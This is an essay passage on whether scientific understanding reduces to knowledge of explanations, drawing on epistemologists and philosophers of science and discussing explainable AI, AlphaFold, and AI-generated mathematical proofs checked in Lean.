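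Grimm's reply depends on readers sharing his judgements about the examples. If they do, Kvanvig has not found a case of understanding without knowledge, though one might still exist.

Khalifa questions whether Nero understands. After a brief conversation, Nero would probably have believed a wrong explanation as readily as the right one. Khalifa thinks understanding requires a reliable ability to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones, and that this matters more than being able to recognise experts. Someone who could spot a bad explanation from a real firefighter would be better placed to understand than someone who could only check uniforms.

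Khalifa also argues that Nero may have knowledge after all. When the outlaw Jesse James's mask slips during a robbery, a bystander who happens to be looking knows who the robber is, even though he was lucky to get the evidence. Nero was also lucky to get his evidence. But the comparison is imperfect, because without his luck the bystander would have had no belief about who the robber was, whereas Nero would have had a false belief, as the driver would have if he had looked at a façade.

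Khalifa then constructs a better case for his opponents. Fiona, a fire investigator, carefully studies the remains of the house and correctly concludes that the breaker box caused the fire. A grounding wire shorted at the same moment but did not cause the fire. If it had, it would have left the same evidence, and Fiona would still have blamed the breaker box. Khalifa argues that her evaluation is unreliable because she cannot rule out a rival explanation that could easily have been true. If readers still feel that she understands, he replies that an investigator who could rule out the wire would understand better.

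This last reply weakens the view. If Fiona has any understanding without knowledge, understanding is not strictly a kind of knowledge, and knowledge is instead the standard we use to judge how good someone's understanding is. Khalifa's 2017 account fits this weaker claim, since his minimal understanding does not require knowledge. The weaker claim is also enough for Doshi-Velez and Kim, because a scientist who wants to understand something well still has reason to seek knowledge of its explanation.

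### What conversion requires

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses a notation that helps to show what conversion involves. Write *t : p* for "*t* explains *p*" and *K* for "she knows that". Let *p* be the fact that the tides rise twice a day. Then:

- *K ∃t (t : p)* means that she knows that something explains the tides.
- *∃t K (t : p)* means that there is a particular explanation that she knows explains them. Wei's logic treats this as knowing why.
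- *∃t₁ ∃t₂ K (t₂ : (t₁ : p))* means that she also knows of something that explains why the first explanation works. In Wei's earlier logic, this is understanding why.

The oceanographer is in the first position before she asks for an explanation, since she has no doubt that the tides have one. Suppose a program then gives her the correct account of the two bulges, and she believes it only because it appeared on the screen. She is not yet in the second position, because she does not know that the account is correct. To reach the third, she would need to know why an uneven pull produces two bulges and not one.

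Wei's 2026 logic replaces the single step from knowing why to understanding why with a series of increasingly demanding levels, and adds a symbol for "understands better than". The lowest level is knowing why, so even this level requires more than Khalifa's minimal understanding, which the oceanographer already has. Wei does not support the reduction, and holds that understanding is more than knowledge. The logic does not specify what makes one level more demanding than another.

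If the program often produces convincing but wrong explanations, it is like the unreliable book, and Grimm would deny that the oceanographer has gained knowledge or understanding from it. If the program is reliable but most similar programs are not, she is in the same position as Kvanvig's reader. The saliency maps that barely changed when researchers reset the network suggest that scientists who use explanation software can easily end up in one of these positions.

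The oceanographer can do better by evaluating the explanation herself. She can rule out the rival explanation that the moon heaps up water only on the side facing it, because a harbour would then have only one high water a day. She can also rule out the sun as the sole cause of the tides, because high water would then come at the same time every day, whereas the gauge shows it arriving about fifty minutes later each day, in step with the moon. Once she has eliminated the rivals that could easily have been true, her belief is safe, even if the program produced the explanation by chance.

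Khalifa's requirement also suggests an experiment that would add to the explanatory effect. After teaching people an explanation, experimenters could show them several plausible rivals and new evidence, then ask which explanation the evidence supports and why. Someone who had merely accepted the correct explanation might still predict the tides well but would have trouble defending it against a good rival.

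## The view that understanding is more than knowledge of explanations

Kvanvig and Pritchard tried to separate understanding from knowledge with examples of lucky belief. Some other critics argue that a person can know an explanation without being able to use it. Others argue that a person can understand something without having an explanation, or that scientists understand the world through models they know to be false. If any of these critics is right, a scientist who asks an AI model only for explanations may be asking for too little.

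### Knowing why without being able to reason from it

Pritchard describes a young boy whose house has burned down. His father correctly tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy has good reason to believe his father, so by ordinary standards he now knows why the house burned down. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and he couldn't say whether the house would have burned if the electricity had been off. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why it burned down but doesn't understand why.

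In 2016 Alison Hills listed the abilities that someone like this boy lacks. Suppose that *q* is the reason why *p*, and that *q′* and *p′* are a similar reason and result. A person who understands why *p* can, in suitable circumstances:

- follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
- explain why *p* in her own words;
- conclude from *q* that *p* is true, or probably true;
- conclude from *q′* that *p′* is true, or probably true;
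- give *q* as the explanation when she learns that *p*;
- give *q′* as the explanation when she learns that *p′*.

The boy can repeat his father's sentence, but if he hears that a neighbour's cable has frayed, he won't conclude that the neighbour's house is in danger.

Hills thinks that testimony, or learning something because someone else asserts it, normally passes on knowledge but not understanding. The father can give his son a fact by stating it, but not an ability. Testimony can still lead to understanding if the listener is well prepared. An electrician who heard the same sentence would see at once how the fire started and could do everything on Hills's list. So the same explanation from the same program might give one scientist understanding and another only a fact to remember. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes de Regt's example of a student who answers that carbon dioxide causes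 global warming. She knows the cause, but she needs a climate model that includes the greenhouse effect to understand how it warms the planet.

Khalifa replies in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* that students who memorise a correct explanation have a low degree of understanding and would gain more by learning further details. This seems right about the boy, since most of the help anyone could give him would be teaching him more facts about electricity and fire.

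But he could memorise those facts too and still be unable to put them together. Khalifa assumes that people who understand are competent enough at deduction to work out what would be possible or necessary given the explanation they know. Critics can object that this brings back the ability Khalifa was trying to do without. Khalifa could answer that ordinary knowledge involves similar abilities. Anyone who knows that it is raining can usually work out that the streets are wet, but nobody concludes from this that knowing it is raining is more than knowledge.

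A scientist needs the ability whether it is part of understanding or a condition for it, so she would have to ask a model for practice as well as an explanation. The oceanographer could ask for descriptions of days she hasn't seen, use the explanation to predict the tide on each, and have the program correct her.

### Recognising consequences without calculating

De Regt extends the idea of ability to scientific theories. *Technological Understanding* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025) quotes the two criteria he gave in 2017. The first is that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. The second is that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

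The kinetic theory of gases, for example, treats a gas as a vast number of molecules flying about and bouncing off the walls of their container. The pressure is the combined effect of their impacts, and the temperature depends on their average energy of motion. Slowly pushing in a piston at constant temperature leaves the molecules moving as fast as before but gives them less far to travel between impacts, so they strike the walls more often and the pressure rises. Heating the gas in a rigid container instead speeds up the molecules, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure again rises.

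The exact calculation follows the same reasoning. A molecule of mass *m* that bounces at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart changes its momentum by 2*mv* each time it hits one of them, and returns to that wall every 2*L*/*v* seconds. It therefore exerts an average force of *mv*²/*L*. For *N* molecules moving in all directions in a volume *V*, the pressure is

*p = Nm⟨v²⟩ / 3V*

where ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. Halving the volume doubles the pressure, which is Boyle's law. Doubling every molecule's speed makes the pressure four times as great, because there are twice as many impacts and each is twice as hard. A student might get correct answers from this formula without seeing why the speed is squared. He can calculate, but he hasn't yet passed de Regt's test.

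The test has a limited scope. According to a review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, he meant it to cover a wide range of quantitative physical sciences. De Jong and De Haro describe it as one way among others to assess intelligibility. They also report a criticism by the philosopher Mieke Boon, who would define intelligibility more broadly as the ability to use a theory in reasoning to solve relevant problems. Her definition would suit a biologist whose theory involves no calculation.

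What scientists find intelligible has also changed over time. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, recall that Lord Kelvin judged whether he understood a subject in physics by whether he could make a mechanical model of it. That approach later failed for quantum theory. Schrödinger complained that physicists could not visualise the new matrix mechanics, while Heisenberg thought that theories nobody could visualise might still provide understanding. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, designed their criterion to accommodate such differences by making intelligibility depend partly on the skills of the scientific community that uses the theory.

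Strevens can reply by distinguishing between understanding a phenomenon and understanding a theory. Understanding a theory means being able to use it to explain a range of phenomena, or at least to follow such explanations. A historian can understand the phlogiston theory in this sense, although nobody has ever understood combustion by using it. De Regt's test may therefore measure how well someone understands kinetic theory, and a person might understand why the pressure rises in one container without being able to apply the theory more widely.

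But a scientist usually wants to work out new cases too, and for that she needs the theory. She would have to ask a model for a few principles, in terms her field already uses, that are simple enough to reason with unaided. If the oceanographer had such principles for the tides, she could roughly predict the effect of a more distant moon without running any software.

### A test for machines that teach

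Mario Krenn and colleagues, in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, turned de Regt and Dieks's account into a test for AI systems. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. They think the oracle would not satisfy scientists, who would also want to grasp how it made the predictions and to develop a feeling for what follows in particular situations. They also think that if a computer found the best material for batteries, chemists would not gain understanding unless they could use the underlying principles elsewhere without a computer.

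Krenn and colleagues give two conditions, either of which would be enough for a machine to count as having gained scientific understanding. One is that it can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context. The other is that it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. The second condition leads to the test:

1. A teacher, either a human or a machine, explains a theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student.
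2. A human referee questions the teacher and the student separately, in various contexts.
3. If the referee can't tell the difference in quality between their non-trivial explanations, the teacher has scientific understanding.

When they searched the literature and surveyed dozens of scientists in 2022, they found no machine that had acquired new scientific understanding by itself. They concede that some results of the test would be unclear. They also deliberately leave open whether the teacher's explanations are true, so a teacher could pass by teaching a false theory well. The test has no comparison group like the one Ai and colleagues use, so a student who already knew the subject might make a poor teacher look good.

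When a person explains something well, we can usually expect her to be good at predicting and controlling it too. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this inference is unsafe for language models, because many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. They compare a model to a jury with a new panel every morning. Each panel reads the notes left by earlier ones, and the jury eventually gives one verdict although no juror has grasped the whole case. A language model could therefore explain the tides very well and still reason badly about an unfamiliar harbour.

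This weakens the test as evidence that the machine understands. But the student is a person, so her good explanations remain fairly strong evidence that she has the other abilities. Her understanding is what matters for Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument. A scientist who followed this approach would ask the model to teach her and then ask someone else to examine her.

### Learning without an explanation

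Peter Lipton at first equated understanding with knowledge of causes, but later argued that understanding need not come from explanations. In "Understanding Without Explanation", published in 2009 after his death, he identified understanding with four kinds of knowledge that explanations provide: knowledge of causes, of what must happen, of what could happen, and of how different phenomena fit together. He then described ways to acquire each kind without an explanation.

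Lipton's example for causes was an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Mars normally drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every two years it appears to move backwards for some weeks. Someone who turns the handle of an orrery can see the earth, on its faster inner orbit, overtake Mars, and can see why Mars would then seem to move backwards. She has learned the cause but may be unable to put it into words. Lipton thought an explanation had to be something people could put into words, so in his view she understands the motion without having an explanation of it. He said much the same of a scientist who becomes an expert at using a complicated machine.

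His example of knowledge of what must happen was Galileo's argument about a light body tied to a heavy one, which Kelp took from him. For knowledge of what could happen, he imagined a rigged boxing match. Baker, the better boxer, has agreed to lose in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Someone who knows only about the agreement is wrong about how Able won, but she still understands something about his victory because she knows that he would have won even without the punch.

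Lipton took his last example from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Physics students learn to solve new problems by seeing their resemblance to ones they have already solved. They learn how different phenomena fit together, although they often can't say what the resemblance is.

Strevens answers the orrery example by arguing that people can grasp an explanation without being able to state it. On his view, the person who turned the handle grasps the correct explanation but is "the wrong person for the job" of communicating it. This preserves his thesis that there is no understanding without explanation, but it stretches the meaning of "asking for an explanation." If someone can grasp an explanation by turning a handle, a scientist who wants explanations from a model might do well to ask for something she can operate.

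Khalifa concedes that people in Lipton's examples have some understanding, but argues that for every way of understanding something without an explanation, there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would provide all of that understanding and more. For example, the person who knows only about the rigged match would understand Able's victory better if she also knew about the punch.

His reply to the Galileo example is that the argument rules out a rival explanation, on which a body's weight determines how fast it falls, and that someone who knew the correct explanation could rule out this rival too. The Newtonian explanation shows what else she would know. Gravity pulls on a body of mass *m* with a force of *GMm*/*r*², where *M* is the mass of the earth, *r* is the distance from its centre and *G* is a constant. A body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, so

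*a = (GMm/r²) / m = GM/r²*

and *m* drops out. A heavier stone feels a stronger pull but is harder to accelerate in exactly the same proportion. This tells us why weight makes no difference, whereas Galileo's argument shows only that it can't.

Khalifa argues that if the physics students' sense of resemblance contains a general pattern of explanation, they have an explanation that they can't articulate. If it doesn't, someone who knew the pattern would understand better than they do. He adds that the other routes to understanding are less dependable. For example, we can infer that strong nuclear interactions conserve parity, a kind of mirror symmetry, because either they do or unicorns exist, and unicorns don't exist. This argument is sound, but it doesn't help us understand why these interactions conserve parity.

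Khalifa makes a good case that explanations set the standard for understanding. But he claims only that a better explanation exists and that someone could know it, even if nobody has found it. A scientist with an opaque model may have to choose between a partial insight now and an explanation that nobody can give her yet. If Lipton is right, she should also ask the model for things other than explanations, such as a simulation she can adjust, limits on what could happen, or a grouping of cases that behave alike.

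The oceanographer would have to use the simulation carefully, because the tide network has learned only from records made under the actual moon, whereas the maker of an orrery builds the known arrangement of the planets into it. She could learn something by varying the air pressure within the range of those records, but if she entered a moon at half its real distance, the forecast might have nothing to do with how the tides would behave.

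### Models that scientists know to be false

Both Khalifa and Strevens require correct explanations, yet physicists routinely explain the behaviour of gases with a model that is not true of any real gas. The *ideal gas* model assumes that molecules take up no room and neither attract nor repel one another at a distance, whereas real molecules have a size and do attract one another. Physicists use the model's assumptions to derive the law *pV = NkT*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is a constant.

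Catherine Elgin calls such devices "felicitous falsehoods". Páez reports that she considers them an essential part of scientific understanding rather than an unfortunate expedient. In her view, a model need only be "true enough" for its purpose. Angela Potochnik similarly argues that science aims at understanding more than at truth, and that idealisations help limited minds pick out causal patterns in a complicated world. If Elgin and Potochnik are right, it is hard to reduce understanding to knowledge, because knowledge requires truth and understanding can essentially depend on falsehoods.

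Defenders of a truth requirement answer that a model's false parts are not part of the explanation. Strevens distinguishes what a model literally describes from its *explanatory content*, the facts that must hold for it to explain anything. When physicists use the ideal gas model to explain why Boyle's law approximately holds, they set the forces between distant molecules to zero. In doing so, they are in effect claiming that these forces make no difference to that result, which can be true even though the forces are real. Similarly, when biologists treat a population as infinite, they are in effect claiming that its size made no difference to the spread of a trait.

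This also helps to explain when the model fails. At ordinary pressures the molecules of air fill less than a thousandth of the space they move in. At several hundred atmospheres their size matters, and physicists need something closer to van der Waals's equation:

*(p + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT*

The term with *a* corrects for the attraction between molecules, and the term with *b* for the room they take up. The ideal gas model explains the pressure well when both corrections are tiny, but not when they are large, because the molecules' size and attraction then make a difference to the pressure.

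The reply is less convincing where scientists don't know how to remove the falsehood. In the standard mathematical treatment of boiling, for example, a perfectly sharp change from liquid to vapour appears only if the liquid contains infinitely many molecules. Robert Batterman and some other philosophers of physics conclude that the infinity is indispensable to the explanation. Strevens could say that the infinity stands for a number so large that its exact size makes no difference. That is plausible for a kettle of water, but it remains open whether every idealisation can be translated this way.

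According to Páez, Kvanvig and others propose a compromise in which only the central propositions behind someone's understanding must be true. For the ideal gas, these might be that molecules move and that their impacts produce pressure. The compromise fits this example well, but it requires some way to decide which propositions are central. For Strevens, they are the claims about what makes a difference.

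Whichever side of this dispute is right, a simplified account is useful to a scientist only if she knows something about its faults. She would have to ask a model for a simplified version, a list of what it leaves out, and the range within which the omissions do not matter. Emily Sullivan has compared opaque machine-learning models with idealised ones, but physicists chose the false assumptions of the ideal gas model and can list them, which gives it an advantage over the tide network.

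### Aiming at understandable AI

Páez thinks the field should drop the label "explainable AI" and aim for "understandable AI". In *Axe the X in XAI* he argues against Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who hold that complexity never makes anything unexplainable. In their view, one could explain a neural network's output by listing all the network's internal settings and inputs and deducing the output from them. This fits the model of explanation that Carl Hempel made standard in the mid-twentieth century, in which explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts.

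Páez objects that a list of settings contains no general laws, and that nobody can make sense of how the settings relate to the original inputs. He also claims that nobody can verify the settings, since many different networks fit the same data equally well. That seems mistaken, because anyone with a trained network's file can read every setting in it. The fact that other networks fit equally well shows only that the data did not determine the settings. But his conclusion doesn't depend on this claim. Even a complete and true list of settings from which Thursday's forecast follows would give the oceanographer none of the abilities that Hills describes.

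Páez proposes counting any method as successful if it produces understanding, whether or not philosophers would call its output an explanation. He measures understanding by what it enables a person to do. Someone who understands a system can tell what it would do if things were different, build a simplified model of it, repair it, or even exploit it. The right test depends on who the person is and what she needs to do.

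His preferred tool is a mimic model, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree. He calls such substitutes "true enough", Elgin's phrase, and follows Potochnik in requiring only that they share the functions that matter to the user. Suppose a substitute for the tide network starts from the water level two weeks ago and adds a centimetre for every hectopascal the pressure has fallen since. The oceanographer can use it to predict the network's output for many days.

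Páez thinks someone using the forecast would learn less from the popular method of reporting a single change that would have altered the output. They might read that the forecast would have been ten centimetres higher if the pressure had been ten hectopascals lower, but they still couldn't tell whether the same fall in pressure would matter as much on another day. Páez thinks understanding includes being able to work out the answers to such further questions oneself.

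Doshi-Velez and Kim could accept much of this, since they too judge a method by what people can do with it. The main difference is that Páez thinks people need to understand the AI system. He expects scientists to need a more detailed causal account than other users do, grounded in what their field already knows, but he leaves its form open. A substitute that is roughly right about the network may be enough for a harbour pilot to anticipate its forecasts. But if the oceanographer wants to present the substitute's rules as facts about the sea, she has to find out which of them are false.

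## The view that science can have knowledge without explanations

The harbour pilots have never asked how the tide network works. They have compared its forecasts with actual water levels for years, and when it forecasts a very high tide for Thursday, they plan for one. Most people would say that the pilots know the tide will be high. If so, they got this knowledge from an opaque model, without having an explanation to convert into knowledge.

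### Knowledge from a reliable process

Philosophers call the theory behind this judgement *reliabilism*. Alvin Goldman gave it its best-known form in 1979. On his account, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. A justified belief is knowledge if it is true, and not just by luck. A sailor who sees a buoy in good light knows it is there, even if she knows nothing about optics.

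Durán and Nico Formanek extended the theory to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They accept that nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, but argue that researchers can still be justified in believing its results. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation: programmers check that the code solves its equations correctly, and researchers compare its results with measurements.
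- Robustness: researchers check whether a result survives reasonable changes to the model's assumptions.
- Track record: earlier uses of the methods have succeeded or failed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge whether the model suits the problem.

The oceanographer could collect similar evidence about the tide network without learning how it makes any of its forecasts. But she does need some evidence. In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man named Norman with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but most readers deny that he knows it. Pilots who trusted an untested network would be in Norman's position.

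It is harder to decide what the network is reliable *at*. Suppose it got 970 of its 980 forecasts for calm days right, but only 8 of its 20 for stormy days. It has been right 97.8 per cent of the time overall and 40 per cent of the time in storms. If Thursday is stormy, it is unclear which figure determines whether the pilots know how high the water will be. Philosophers call this the generality problem. An explanation could help. If the oceanographer learned that the network gives almost no weight to the wind, she would expect it to fail in storms. But she could also find the weakness by sorting the old forecasts by weather. The explanation is more useful for conditions that her records do not include.

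Maya Krishnan takes the argument further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to justify believing an algorithm's output, prevent discrimination, or settle a disagreement between the algorithm and another source. She thinks there may be other ways to do each of these, such as testing the algorithm or examining its training data. She also complains that nobody has defined interpretability clearly enough to make it a sensible goal. Her argument applies very well to the pilots, but less well to someone who wants to know why the tide rises, since that person wants an explanation for its own sake.

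### What biologists know about protein shapes

Protein-structure prediction is probably the best scientific example for this view. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind entered its AlphaFold 2 system in a blind contest to predict structures that experimenters had determined but not yet published. Its median error for the backbone of a protein was about one ångström, less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The next best team's error was nearly three times as large. DeepMind and its partners have since published more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

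Biologists now use these predictions routinely but do not treat them as conclusive. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with crystallographic data and found that many matched remarkably closely, but some parts that AlphaFold had rated very reliable did not. They recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a confidence score. This eases the generality problem because a biologist can look up how often predictions with that score have been right.

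The developers of AlphaFold could train and test it without defining knowledge, because they wanted the positions of atoms and could measure how far each predicted position was from the real one. When researchers can check answers to a scientific question this way, they can aim for the answer directly, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's claim that asking for explanations is the best anyone can do looks too strong.

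A biologist who has a protein's predicted structure may still not know why the protein takes that shape or how it folds. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, describes AlphaFold, which predicts such structures, as an advanced instrument because people chose its design, its training goal and the problem it solves. He worries more about AI systems that produce whole theories. Chess players trust an engine's move because the engine wins, even when no grandmaster can explain it. Jeannot fears that scientists could come to trust theories in the same way, and that these theories would predict experiments accurately but be impossible for people to argue about or extend.

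### Two accounts of scientific progress

Whether that would be a loss depends partly on what counts as progress in science. Alexander Bird argued in 2007 that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge. He imagined a community that forms its beliefs by an irrational method, such as astrology, and happens to get a series of true ones. Bird denied that this is progress, because the beliefs are true only by luck. On his account, each protein structure biologists come to know is progress, whether or not anyone can explain it.

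Finnur Dellsén replied in 2016 that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. He gave the example of Einstein's explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid. Einstein published it in 1905, before anyone had enough evidence to know it was correct. Dellsén thinks physics made progress then, and not only when the evidence arrived. Conversely, he thinks scientists who discover a meaningless correlation gain knowledge but make no progress.

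Dellsén's definition includes prediction as well as explanation, so it isn't obvious how it applies to AlphaFold. Biologists can predict more protein structures than before. But someone who types in a sequence and reads off a shape has not clearly grasped how to predict it, any more than someone using a calculator has grasped how to take a square root.

### Verified and understood findings

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) build on Dellsén's account. They start with an oracle that answers every question correctly without giving reasons, like the one Krenn and colleagues imagined. They also assume that AI already does the main work of science better than people do, with fewer mistakes, less bias and less effort, so that better models cannot refute their argument. They still think people should do science, because one of its indispensable aims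 is "durable, collective human understanding". This understanding can be spread across many people, but they must pass it on to new researchers.

They distinguish three dimensions of this understanding:

- *Comprehension*: people can explain a finding's claims, assumptions, methods and limitations.
- *Critical assessment*: people can challenge the finding and reject it if necessary.
- *Capability retention*: the community can still do the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

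These resemble the abilities on Hills's list, but they belong to a community rather than one person. A community can have one without another. Biologists can criticise AlphaFold's predictions because they can still determine structures by experiment. If laboratories stopped training people to do this, existing predictions would be as accurate as before, but biologists could no longer check new ones.

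Heidari and Mohseni call a finding *verified* if someone has checked its correctness by methods the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An *understood* finding is a verified one that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. They expect AI to produce verified findings faster than people can understand them, and propose four rules for managing the gap:

- Labelling: a paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
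- Dependence: an argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
- Building understanding: funders pay for the work of explaining verified findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- Priority: this work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many others depend on, and those that bear on which questions matter and what results mean for people.

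A reliabilist could accept the first two rules without giving up much. They are also fairly easy to enforce, because reviewers can test whether a scientist can explain her result even though they cannot see whether she used AI.

### The cost in lives and the reliance on experts

The most serious objection to this view is that understanding takes time. If AI could find a cure years sooner without anyone understanding it, insisting on human-led research would lead to avoidable deaths. Heidari and Mohseni answer that they want to control which findings count as understood, not which treatments doctors may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and still use lithium that way. A treatment that AI finds could go to patients as soon as clinical trials show that it works, labelled "verified but not yet understood". Heidari and Mohseni add that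 when nobody understands a finding, people are less able to anticipate and correct the consequences of using it, and that humanity may one day have to rebuild or replace the systems it depends on.

They also allow an exception for emergencies, when scientists may skip the work of understanding during the research. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, researchers must disclose the decision, and the results must get priority for later study. A fast-moving epidemic might leave little time for the democratic decision.

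Heidari and Mohseni concede a good deal to the reliabilist in these answers. By letting doctors act on clinical trials alone, they accept the reliabilist's standard for using a treatment, because a trial tests reliability. They also admit that money spent on understanding results that already work can't be spent on finding new ones. The two sides still disagree about how much science should spend on understanding such results.

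The other objection is that scientists already rely on things they don't understand. John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that some physics papers have so many authors, with such different skills, that none of them could justify the whole result alone. Heidari and Mohseni report a recent version of the argument from Ortmann, who holds that people can rely on AI as long as they have established that it is reliable. In *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), Eric Schulz and others say they think working with a language model is much like working with a research assistant who can do excellent work but can also make mistakes, so scientists should check what it produces.

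Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a physicist relies on a colleague, someone still has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them responsible. They contrast this with relying on an AI output that no human understands. The reply explains why the two kinds of reliance differ, but it does not show that the second fails to provide knowledge. They grant that reliability "may suffice for knowledge" and base their argument on understanding as a separate aim.

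A reliable model can sometimes provide knowledge without explanations, so Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 argument would be stronger if they had named understanding, rather than knowledge, as the goal.

### The four-colour theorem and the purpose of proof

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof more reliably than any person, so the difference between knowing and understanding is unusually sharp. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. To prove it, mathematicians suppose that some map needs five colours and consider the smallest such map. They draw a dot for each country and a line between each pair of neighbours. With *V* dots there can be at most 3*V* − 6 lines if no lines cross. Each line has two ends, so the average number of neighbours is at most

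*2(3V − 6) / V = 6 − 12/V*

This is less than six, so some country has five neighbours or fewer. Suppose it has three. If we shrink that country to nothing, the remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough. When we put the country back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free for it. So the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain a country with three neighbours.

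A cleverer version of this reasoning deals with four neighbours, but nobody found a similarly short argument for five. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken replaced that case with a list of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. They proved that the smallest map that needed five colours would have to contain at least one arrangement on the list, and used a computer to check that it could not contain any of them.

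Mathematicians debated whether Appel and Haken had proved the four color theorem or merely shown that it was true. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians accepted the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program that checked the cases. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version of the whole proof that a computer had checked step by step, including the parts that people had originally checked by hand. This made the theorem more certain without making the list of cases any more illuminating.

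William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, discussed the controversy in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true but also wanted to understand the proof, so the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He believed the purpose of a mathematician's work was to advance human understanding of mathematics.

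He had learned this partly from his own mistakes. Early in his career he proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. Plenty of problems remained, but his papers were hard to read and people assumed he would soon solve everything. When he moved to another area of geometry, he worked harder to explain his ideas. In 2026 Jarod Alper and fifteen others published the Leiden Declaration on artificial intelligence and mathematics. According to Heidari and Mohseni, it bases its norms on the same value of understanding.

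### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more results from an unreleased model than even Thurston could have produced. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the release contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27 per cent.

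Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every logical step of a Lean proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the 719 manuscripts, or about 42 per cent, had Lean proofs of their main results.

For the rest, readers had only the model's written argument. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one argument that the other two papers depended on. It also revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

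Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Someone who believes one of these unchecked results may be right, but a reliabilist has little reason to call that belief knowledge until people know how often the model is wrong. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. This would make the model's track record more useful as evidence, though it wouldn't show how many of the claimed solutions are false.

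A Lean proof is much better evidence, but someone who understands the problem still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists this as the first of four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, asks about any such proof. The others are whether the code runs, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Software can settle these three fairly well, but Buzzard noted in November that nobody had yet run the tools for the last two on many of OpenAI's October results.

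Even a correct Lean proof may have little to do with the paper published with it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and gave both a written proof and a Lean proof. Alexander Bastounis, Anders Hansen and a colleague showed that the two do not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. A mathematician who studied the paper to learn why the result holds would be relying on an explanation that does not match the proof the computer checked.

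Few of the October results counted as understood soon after their release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI, which roughly matches Heidari and Mohseni's third rule.

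### From a checked proof to an explained one

One of the October manuscripts claimed a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. According to the hypothesis, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Six weeks after that manuscript, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a checked proof of the whole hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read.

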